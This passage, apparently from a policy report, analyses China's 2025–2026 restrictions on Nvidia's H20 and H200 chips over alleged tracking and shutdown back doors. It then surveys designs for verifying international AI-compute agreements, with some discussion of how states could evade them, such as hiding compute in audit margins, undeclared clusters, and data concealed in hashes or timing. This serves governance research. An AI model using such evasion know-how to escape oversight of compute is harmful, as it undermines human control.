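In the terms of securitization theory, the CAC and the Ministry of State Security both made securitizing moves, but the ministry's was stronger. The ministry named China's national security as the referent object. The CAC named the network and data security of Chinese users and did not suggest that anyone's survival was at stake, so its announcement barely qualifies under the strict 1998 definition.

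The legal basis was also ordinary. The CAC invoked the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The articles that Geopolitechs identifies let officials summon companies that operate networks or process data, and it is not obvious that a chip seller does either. A summons is not usually a penalty. The Cybersecurity Law separately allows fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for suppliers that fail to fix known defects. That is roughly the price of half a dozen H20s, and Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands of them.

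Because the legal threat was so small, the announcement probably mattered more as a message to Nvidia, Congress, and the Chinese companies that buy AI chips. It showed Congress that an American company could lose its Chinese sales over tracking. The Chinese buyers were probably the most important audience, because they could cancel orders without any official having to prove anything.

Experts played a supporting role, as Hansen and Nissenbaum's account of computer security would predict. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) quotes Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, as saying that the summons followed international practice. But Pan left open whether Nvidia's chips had back doors, speaking of what would happen "if" they did.

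### Who were the "US AI experts"?

The CAC did not name the experts it cited. The German technology site Heise, in *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), asked who they were and said it knew of no confirmation that mature tracking or shutdown technology existed.

The tracking claim probably came from the debate over the American bill, during which independent experts had told Reuters that tracking was readily available. Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, had said that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that Nvidia had not publicly confirmed any of this. Still, a Chinese official who read the coverage could fairly conclude that Americans with technical training thought tracking was ready.

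American policy research is a likely source of the shutdown claim. To support its case for operating licences, CNAS's January 2024 report noted that chips from Nvidia and other companies already had many of the necessary security features. After the summons, Durdu wrote in *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, that American AI chips "may already integrate" functions for licence locking and for monitoring and restricting use. These functions closely resemble CNAS's proposals, but Durdu attributes the list to "U.S. intelligence insights".

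The CAC's wording is similar to a think tank's account of what engineers could build. If the CAC relied on that account, it treated a description of what was possible as evidence of what Nvidia had built. The similarity doesn't prove this, though, and the CAC may have relied on something else.

The CAC's tracking claim was mostly right, as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software showed five months later. Its shutdown claim has much weaker support, because a licence scheme would have needed new firmware. The CAC called both technologies "mature", which made shutdown, a proposal for the future, sound like an existing feature of the H20. Nvidia similarly treated tracking and kill switches as one danger when it lobbied Congress.

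### Micron and the procedure behind the threat

Chinese buyers had a recent reason to take the summons seriously. Since April 2020 China has had a formal cybersecurity review, which can end in a ban. Any of 13 ministries and agencies may request a review if it believes a product affects national security. The Cybersecurity Review Office then needs approval for the review from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a top Communist Party committee under Xi Jinping. The commission is therefore the enabling audience for a formal review.

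The CAC opened a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that the company had failed. Operators of critical information infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, had to stop buying its products. Geopolitechs reports that other Chinese companies became highly cautious, although the ruling did not bind them.

That June, Micron told investors that about half of its revenue from customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong was at risk, equal to a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide sales. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered, but would keep selling to Chinese carmakers and phone makers.

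The review therefore closed one part of Micron's market and left others open. A government worried mainly about sabotage of important computers would do this, but so would one that wanted to favour domestic suppliers where they, or Korean ones, could fill the gap. The CAC published no technical evidence that might distinguish the two motives.

### From private notices to a customs block

Officials acted against Nvidia without waiting for a review. On 12 August 2025, less than two weeks after the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. According to Durdu, officials also called in ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu to explain why they relied on the chip.

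State media outlets and others with official links called the H20 unsafe, technologically inferior and bad for the environment, though only the first of these is a security complaint. In *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, a commentary for the state news agency Xinhua, Zeng (2025) accused Washington of the "instincts of a surveillance empire". Zeng's strongest evidence was a quotation from Nvidia's own chief security officer, David Reber, who had called kill switches and compulsory tracking "an open invitation for disaster". Reber was trying to persuade Americans not to require such features, but Zeng quoted him to show Chinese readers what Americans had in mind.

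The restrictions soon spread beyond the H20. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that China had ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

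The November order is hard to explain as a response to the American tracking bill, because the order covered all foreign AI chips. It would have applied even to an American chip proven to contain no tracker.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far stronger chip, and in January 2026 the United States began reviewing export applications case by case. That week, Reuters reported, Chinese customs officers told agents that the H200 was not allowed into China.

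The American arrangement created one new technical reason for caution. The chips, made in Taiwan, passed through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff, before going on to China. This route gave American officials an opportunity to tamper with them, as the NSA had done with network equipment. A Chinese security engineer could reasonably have objected to the route even if the chip's design contained no backdoor.

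### Ten thousand chips at a time

Chinese officials loosened the block in July 2026, telling Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. Each company had to say how many it needed and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) adds that buyers would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, and cites analysts who describe the policy as a way to ease a shortage of training chips while Chinese manufacturers caught up.

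By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The United States had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but Chinese regulators wanted most of them kept off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong.

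In November, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, put the stockpile at about 600,000 chips. Hong Kong could not use that many, since at 700 watts each they would draw 420 megawatts before cooling.

Beijing approved H200 imports in batches large enough to help its leading companies but too small to meet their demand. The H200 does the arithmetic for training about as fast as the older H100. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H200s would need about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The chips in Hong Kong could finish it in five days if anyone could power and connect them all.

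Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### What Chinese officials said about the American bill in 2026

In July 2026, after senators moved to put the Chip Security Act in the defence bill, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang told Washington to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, and warned of damage to global supply chains. In the remarks Chow quotes, Liu did not mention back doors or tracking, although the CAC had cited the American tracking plans a year earlier. The omission is only weak evidence that China has changed its mind, because Liu was responding to three measures at once and the other two are plain export restrictions.

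China's objections continued in November. Asked about American efforts to stop Chinese companies from using American computing power abroad, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said that disrupting supply chains benefited nobody, according to Eastmoney's *美方正推动新法案阻止中国公司远程使用美国境外算力 外交部回应* (2026). On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued its licensing rule for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

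| Date | Speaker | Said to be threatened | Said to be the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2025 | Ministry of State Security | National security | Back doors in foreign technology |
| 31 July 2025 | CAC | Chinese users' networks and data | Tracking and shutdown in the H20 |
| July 2026 | Embassy in Washington | Global supply chains | American export bills |
| 17 November 2026 | Commerce ministry | "Sovereignty, security and development interests" | Limits on access to American chips |

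Sovereignty appears explicitly only in the last row, in a complaint that the United States withholds its chips. Eleven days earlier, Reuters had reported that Beijing itself was holding back 600,000 of them. The two positions are compatible if Beijing mainly fears depending on a rival, since a government can want access to foreign chips and still want to decide how many its companies use.

The ministry's objections to the American rule are harder to reconcile with a serious fear of back doors. The rule would make it more difficult for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips in places like Malaysia. A company that rents them sends its data to the same suspect hardware, in a foreign-controlled building. The ministry may simply object on principle to American rules that reach into third countries, but defending the use of these chips would be odd if it believed they were spying on Chinese users.

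### Did the security language cause the refusal?

China's treatment of Nvidia's H20 and H200 suggests that fear of back doors did not decide its policy. The two chips share an architecture and a manufacturer, so a back door in one would be grounds for suspecting the other. If that fear had been decisive, officials should have treated the chips about equally or waited for Nvidia to pass an inspection. Instead, they discouraged the H20, which Chinese products could more easily replace, and eventually admitted some H200s, which are more than six times as fast at the arithmetic used in training. Reports attribute the easing to demand for computing power, not to a finding that the chips were safe.

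Industrial interest explains this pattern well. Chinese officials wanted companies to run finished models on domestic processors but allowed the H200 for training, where domestic chips lagged. *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, summarises a *Financial Times* report that Beijing wanted the chips kept outside the mainland to support Chinese chipmakers. Storing the chips in Hong Kong protects the chipmakers' home market but does little about a hidden circuit.

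Chinese buyers did not seem to fear Nvidia's chips either. By October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia card, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Even Northwestern Polytechnical University, which China accused the NSA of hacking in 2022, had reportedly obtained several H200s. Asked about this in November, Mao said she was not aware of the situation, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

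Bargaining is a less convincing version of the interest explanation. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, notes that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm, which suggests pressure for a better offer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly said that the H20 was several generations behind and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks insulting and looked for ways to restrict purchases. China's commerce ministry denied ever asking for the H20's return, evidently to avoid owing anything for it.

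But when the US offered the better H200, China first stopped it at customs. A government holding out for concessions would normally accept some of them when offered. Lutnick's remarks may have mattered because he and Bessent had said openly that selling the H20 would hold back a Chinese competitor, which officials who feared dependence already believed.

Technical risk still explains part of the policy. The August 2025 notices were strictest for government and security work, where a back door would do the most harm, and the Micron ruling had made a similar distinction. A purely protectionist policy would have concentrated on the internet companies that buy the most chips. Officials probably did worry about foreign hardware in sensitive places, as they had long before the Chip Security Act. But there is little sign that they investigated the H20. The CAC asked for documents, which cannot show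 that a chip has no hidden function. Britain had dealt with the same problem by having a laboratory examine Huawei's source code, and Chinese encryption officials had insisted on reading source code in 2008.

The framing explanation fits the evidence least well. It predicts that leaders who raise an alarm will find it hard to back down, but Beijing backed down at least partly within a year, without announcing that the danger had passed. This was easy because Chinese officials had mostly imposed the restrictions through private notices and instructions to customs agents, which they could reverse privately. Khrushchev, by contrast, had publicly committed himself to a maximum of three inspections. The alarm may have helped Chinese officials at the start by giving companies a respectable reason to turn down a chip they wanted.

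Chinese officials also separate commercial interests from security less sharply than the three explanations assume. In September 2025 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity came from countries that suppressed its cyber technology industry (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). On that view, a subsidy or an import limit that helps a Chinese chipmaker is itself a security measure. An official who holds it could sincerely cite national security while protecting Huawei's sales, and would keep restricting foreign chips even if Nvidia answered every question about back doors.

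### American tracking and verification by agreement

Since July 2025, Chinese critics have objected to chip tracking that the United States would require of other countries but not of itself. Zeng complained that someone could disable a chip "without user consent" and that Washington would control the device. The CAC objected to features that American lawmakers wanted. None of these critics was responding to a proposal that would give Chinese inspectors the same information about American chips.

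State media published conflicting views on which kinds of tracking were acceptable. Zeng cited the trackers that American officials had hidden in server shipments as proof of a surveillance empire, while Durdu cited them as evidence that the United States could enforce its export rules without building anything into the chip, and called for "transparent, and privacy-respecting solutions". Durdu's article is an opinion piece, not government policy, but CGTN published it, so a state broadcaster was apparently willing to print an argument for accepting some checks on where chips go.

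A reciprocal agreement would answer several of these objections, because consent would be explicit and neither government would hold the only key. China would still fear depending on American chips.

The Ministry of State Security's warning raises a more practical difficulty, because it listed maintenance functions and update channels among the dangers, and a verification device that a foreign company could update would have both. The ministry prefers chips that China makes and controls, which suggests that Beijing would resist a Chinese-built device less, though Americans would then have to decide whether to believe the device's reports. China's own 2026 proposals for verifiable AI safety are better evidence of what it might accept than its officials' statements about the H20.

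## Verification designs of 2025 and 2026 and the fear of spying

Chinese officials have objected to chips that report to the US government, that an American company can update, or that someone abroad might switch off. Since late 2024, several research groups have looked for ways to check AI development without those features. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country's declared computers do only what it says they do, and find any it has not declared. The first task causes most of the fear of spying, because it means letting a rival's staff or equipment into a data centre.

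### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed the options in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose staff have since drafted a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development. They concluded that most of the mechanisms would need years of research before use, but that governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. This works equally well for Huawei and Nvidia chips, and it gives nobody a way to shut a chip down.

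Counting chips does not show what they are doing. A nuclear inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that "computations do not leave physical traces".

Scher and Thiergart consider restricting the cables a promising remedy. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128. Chips within a group could exchange data at full speed. The connection out of the group would be fast enough to send text answers to customers but too slow for training a large model, because training requires the groups to keep sending each other huge updates. RAND's "fixed set" would impose much the same limit inside the chip, where an exporter might later tighten it. The owner's engineers can see a limit in the cabling, and nobody can change it from abroad. But researchers keep finding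 ways to train models with less communication, so the permitted speed would have to fall over time.

Inspectors also remember what they see. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the July 2025 report from Oxford, considers severe precautions for staff who examine secret records. These staff might send out only one yes-or-no judgement at a time and stay out of government and AI company jobs for some years. At the extreme, they would live in an isolated facility for years. The report considers such isolation unworkable in most situations, but after the CIA used the UN inspections in Iraq to spy, a government could reasonably ask for something like it.

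### Checking a computation without seeing it

The main proposal in the Oxford report would let computers do the examining. It needs some narrow-purpose hardware in each country's data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. A check would go roughly as follows:

1. The inspected country runs its work in its own data centre and keeps a full record of it.
2. As the work proceeds, equipment in the building calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of each piece of data and sends only the hashes to the other government.
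3. Later, the country loads the encrypted record into the second data centre, which is on neutral territory and under both governments' guard. Computers there recalculate the hashes, and any alteration shows up as a mismatch.
4. The other government loads its tests, which also stay secret.
5. The computers run the tests on the record, give both governments the results and erase the record.

The hashes fix the evidence at the time of the work, so the inspected country can hand over the record weeks later but cannot rewrite it in the meantime. The inspectors get an answer without seeing the measurements behind it, as with the information barriers that engineers developed for warheads.

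The equipment in step 2 could be the AI chips themselves. Recent Nvidia chips have a feature called confidential computing, which hides data from whoever runs the machine and produces a signed statement of which program ran. Alternatively, separate devices in the network could record all traffic between groups of chips, but not the traffic inside a group, which is too heavy to record.

The Oxford report estimates that engineers could design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months of focused effort. The whole system would take longer. The report judges that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious work. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can spread training over many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret purposes.

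Some information could still leak. A power meter that takes a thousand readings a second can reveal data from inside a chip, so inspectors would have to rely on averages. The report also suggests sealing military computers in shipping containers that report on themselves from undisclosed places. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and locate each container by when its sensors register the shock. The report suggests shielding and less precise sensors, and calls the whole idea speculative.

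Under the basic scheme, a rival could disable very little. Each government might reserve the right to wipe the computers in the neutral data centre if it feared a raid, but this would destroy the means of checking and leave both countries' own data centres running. Two optional additions would give a rival more power. In one, equipment locks each finished model with two keys, one from each government, until the model passes the tests. If the governments fell out, the inspected country might never be able to use a model it had paid to train. In the other, governments gradually move ordinary AI work to neutral territory, so they would lose the computers there if they left the agreement. Both additions discourage cheating and withdrawal by giving a foreign government something to withhold, and Chinese critics of American chips already fear that kind of foreign control.

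The neutral data centre is also the least certain part of the plan. It would hold the secrets of both powers, and according to the report, some of its security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Neutral territory alone would not reassure anyone who remembers Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines while secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence.

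### Who would build the equipment

The Ministry of State Security's warning about hidden functions in foreign chips is hard to refute by examining a chip. An advanced processor has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. According to the Oxford report, there is no known way to image them all without destroying the chip, or to prove that another chip is identical to one that engineers have taken apart. The two governments could watch the chip being made, but then Nvidia and its manufacturer would have to expose their most valuable trade secrets.

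The report therefore favors checking outside the AI chip, in devices that don't need the latest technology. Engineers can inspect simpler chips made with older methods, and the two governments could supervise a factory that makes them.

If the United States and China cannot agree on one device, each could supply its own. Both devices would tap the same cable and calculate the same hashes, but only the inspected country's device would store the data. If either device produced a false hash, the two hashes would not match, and a third device from another country could help show which was wrong. Because the hashes have to match, the foreign device could not hide stolen data in them. It might still hide data in the timing of its messages, or contain a radio, so the inspected country would want to take a few copies apart.

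*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a related idea for the whole data centre. Its "Secure Gateway Device" would tap the line connecting the building to the outside world and keep evidence of the traffic for later checks. This would require no changes to the AI chips, whoever made them, and far fewer cables to monitor. But the design is still schematic, and a record of what crosses the boundary is incomplete evidence of what happened inside. Someone could also hide data in the last digits of ordinary-looking numbers, a risk the Oxford report raises for boundary checks in general.

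New features inside the chip would take longest. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that features a capable state could not easily defeat in secret would take two to five years to develop. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they had seen no significant progress and thought the work would take another two to five years. Manufacturers would then have to replace or refit the chips already in use.

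| Approach | Lead time | Would it work on chips made by the inspected country? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and slow cables | Inspectors and cameras now, cables after minor changes | Yes |
| Recording devices in the network | Months for the devices, years for the full system | Yes |
| Secure processor added beside the chip (flexHEG) | Under two years to design and test one version | Yes, if the owner allows the refit |
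| Confidential computing in existing chips | Available on recent Nvidia chips | Only if the other side trusts the maker's keys |
| New features inside the chip | Two to five years, then replacement of older chips | Only if the other side trusts the maker's keys |

The last column matters more each year as China makes more of its own chips, because neither the Trusted Platform Module nor its Chinese counterpart solved the problem of trusting a rival's keys.

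The secure processor, which Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse support, would address the fear of spying by applying the agreed rules on the spot, so the chip would not have to "call home". All parties could also examine its published design. The processor would reveal less information than a recording device, but it could block work or disable the chip. A government with secrets to protect might prefer it, while one that mainly fears losing its computers in a crisis would be better off with the recording device.

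### Six layers, and an account of chip-hours

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. One uses security features in the chips. Two use equipment outside the chips, namely network taps and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. A complete version of any one of the six could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat them all.

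The redundancy also means that a political objection to one device need not end the negotiation. China could refuse to rely on features in American chips and still offer network taps and interviews, and the United States could decide whether that was enough.

The sensor layer works like an audit. The operator declares every large job. Inspectors estimate the building's total computing from the power readings and re-run random pieces of the declared jobs, much as Shavit proposed. They then subtract the declared work from the total to see whether the remainder is big enough to hide a violation.

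A million H100s provide 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If inspectors cannot account for 1% of the computing, or 7.2 million chip-hours a month, an operator could hide a forbidden run of that size in the margin of error and finish it in about ten months. A country with 10,000 chips would need about 80 years to do so with the same 1% margin. The audit therefore has to be most accurate in the countries with the most chips, the United States and China, which also have the most secrets to protect.

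Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. For instance, nobody can reliably detect code and data written to defeat checks that re-run jobs. The layers that depend on people could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. These layers also raise their own sovereignty problem, because a scheme that rewards a Chinese engineer for reporting to foreigners looks much like recruiting a spy.

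### How many chips to check

Re-running every job would cost too much, so inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose a country misuses 1% of its declared chips. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on an innocent chip, so the chance that 300 checks find at least one misused chip is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

This result is almost the same whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million, which makes sampling attractive for a small inspectorate. But the result assumes that every check is reliable and that the list of chips is complete. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

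| Chips misused | Chance that a check recognises misuse | Chance that 300 checks find any | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of declared chips | 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 1% of declared chips | 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% of declared chips | 100% | 26% | 2,995 |
| Only undeclared chips | Any | 0% | No number is enough |

The percentage of misused chips that matters depends on the size of the stock. One per cent of 100,000 chips is 1,000, which would need almost eight years for a run of 10^26 operations. One per cent of ten million is 100,000, which could finish the same run in a month. Negotiators would do better to agree on the number of misused chips they want to detect and calculate the sample size from that.

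False accusations could do as much damage as missed violations. If a check wrongly reports misuse 1% of the time, an honest country that undergoes 300 checks has a 95% chance of being falsely accused at least once. Inspectors would need a way to repeat a suspicious check privately before either government publicized the result.

Sampling is also much less useful to an inspected country searching for a planted device. The Oxford report notes that random inspection works against a scheme that requires many altered parts, but not against one that needs only a single altered part to steal secrets. If an inspectorate brings in 1,000 recording devices and one has a hidden transmitter, the host has only a 30% chance of finding it by taking 300 apart. This is a good reason to use a few devices at the boundary instead of thousands inside.

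### Chips that nobody has declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. It divides the task into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that have escaped it. The proposals focus most on the monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing.

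Public records give a rough idea of how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, which is probably far smaller because many of those chips must belong to small companies that nobody has catalogued.

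A data centre is recognisable mainly by its cooling equipment. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look odd on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study is weak evidence and that intelligence agencies may do better, but they warn that nobody can fully rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government deliberately conceals it. A site with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, and one with 100,000 would need about a month.

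The plan for new chips relies on how few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory, and ASML makes the machines needed to print the circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building. Any factory whose output they could not track would have to stop production.

China's own chip industry makes this plan harder. The factories are not secret, but counting their output would require inspectors inside them. Those inspectors would learn how many working chips China gets from each batch, and so where its production is weakest. American officials who design export controls would want this information. China would have to believe that the inspectorate would not share it, and the United States has given China little reason to believe that.

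*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments have a limited time in which chip production is concentrated enough for hardware controls to work. American export controls have probably shortened that time by giving China a stronger reason to build a separate supply chain.

### Falling compute needs

The number of chips worth hiding is also falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that takes 29,000 H100s for a hundred days now would take about 9,700 after one year, which is near the limit of what the satellite software could find, and about 1,100 after three years.

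By 2025 a limit of 10^26 operations was already too high to catch some models near the frontier. Scher and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10^24. A treaty that banned only runs above 10^26, or a reporting rule like Biden's, would have missed both. Developers also publish so little that confident estimates exist for only some models, so a government should be cautious about using such figures to accuse a rival.

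Chips still matter, because more computing makes models more capable and developers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. An agreement might therefore hold up better if it limited the total computing available for AI development as well as the largest single run. But it would also be more intrusive, because inspectors would have to distinguish research from everything else a data centre does.

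### A draft treaty with an off switch

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025 deals with falling compute needs by setting very low limits and restricting research. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22, which 16 H100s can reach in about a week. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building under continuous monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and better AI chips, because either would make violations easier to hide.

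An Executive Council would run the system, with the United States and China as its first members. The draft's list of possible methods includes "remote deactivation capabilities" that would let the council disable chips whose compliance nobody could verify. Koopmanschap and Barten found kill switches in four of the eight proposals they examined, including this draft and a later edition of the MIRI survey, but not in the Oxford report or the six-layer scheme. Baker and colleagues advise caution about any verification tool that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

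If both founding members, China and the United States, had to agree before the council could switch off a chip, each could veto the disabling of its own chips, and the switch would threaten only other countries. India or France might then reasonably ask why it should give two rivals joint control of its data centres. If one member could act alone, neither China nor the United States would be likely to sign.

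The remote switch may also be unnecessary for most purposes. Another clause requires the owner to turn off any hardware that inspectors cannot verify, and lets inspectors confirm that it stays off. As long as the owner cooperates, this would stop the chips just as well and leave the owner in control of the shutdown. A remote switch helps only when a government has decided to break the agreement, which is also when it would most fear an attack on its computers. By then, that government would have had years to look for a way to disconnect the switch.

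A rival would learn much more under this treaty than under the Oxford scheme. Each country would hand over a register of its clusters, with their locations and, where available, the chips' serial numbers. For training runs above the lower limit, it would also have to give the treaty's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each of these runs in writing, so either side's inspectors could block a fairly small project in the other country. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, but acknowledges that other countries might find this unfair. These are also the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

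The draft's preamble says that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". This is a plain case of macrosecuritization, because the draft uses a threat to humanity to justify powers that no government would grant in ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expected the most demanding controls to require this kind of justification. The paper also says that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and proposes starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

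### Objections that engineering can and cannot answer

A verification system could leave out most of what Chinese regulators complained about in the H20. It does not need a shutdown command, and inspectors can count chips that do not transmit their location. Software updates could require both governments' signatures. Each country could use AI chips it made itself and share only the recording devices, which both would help to build. The agreement would then no longer depend on Nvidia's chips being free of back doors, which this arrangement would not prove.

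In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better equipment can make inspections expose fewer secrets, but it cannot hide the fact being verified. A limit on the number of chips requires a count of the chips, and the count shows how strong or weak a country is. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness, and a Chinese leader whose chip industry was further behind than foreigners believed would have a similar reason to refuse inspection.

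Other objections concern power and would remain even if the equipment worked perfectly. Somebody has to decide what happens after a bad result, and a country that depends on foreign chips can lose its supply whatever the recording devices show. A freeze also favours whoever is ahead when it begins. The MIRI draft's restrictions on chip research would stop China from catching up in manufacturing, much as the American proposal of 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union behind in missiles. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an agreement may be unnecessary for a time if export controls and tight security preserve the American lead. A Chinese official who read that could conclude that Washington would want verification only once its lead was in danger.

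Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze sovereignty or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They say such obstacles may stop an agreement before the technical limits do. Leaving these obstacles out affects how they rank the problems. Tracking new chips looks easier than finding hidden ones if every government admits inspectors to its factories and halts production on request. If China refuses, tracking new chips could fail first.

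A jointly built recording device would also help to show why a government was refusing verification. A government that feared only foreign back doors should be willing to discuss a device that its own engineers had helped to build and could take apart. If it still refused, it more likely wanted to hide its strength, protect its industry or avoid any limit at all. The designs exist mostly on paper, so for now a government can reject the idea without revealing its reason.

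## US-China talks on AI in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. While their officials argued about chips, the two leaders agreed to set up a dialogue, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these commitments requires inspectors or recording devices, so the talks have not tested how either government would respond to a verification proposal.

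### From Geneva to Shanghai

The two governments had held talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, but reached very limited consensus and no agreement, according to Geopolitechs. At that meeting, China objected strongly to American export controls on AI chips. China's foreign ministry led its delegation, with technical agencies in support, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks largely as a way to stabilize the overall relationship.

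In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the Washington summit, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration.

Trump and Xi revived the idea of US-China talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The two governments' accounts of the summit already differed. Liu (2026) concludes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that Washington publicized deals while Beijing promoted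 a doctrine, and that the ambiguity suited both governments.

On 17 July Xi gave a keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in the event's nine-year history. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI "always under human control". MIRI campaigns for a treaty, so it has a reason to collect such statements. Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which a government can organise without admitting foreign inspectors. None of the lines MIRI quotes proposes that countries check one another.

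In the speech, Xi also promoted the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had founded the day before. No major Western democracy joined. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

### Two versions of the Washington agreement

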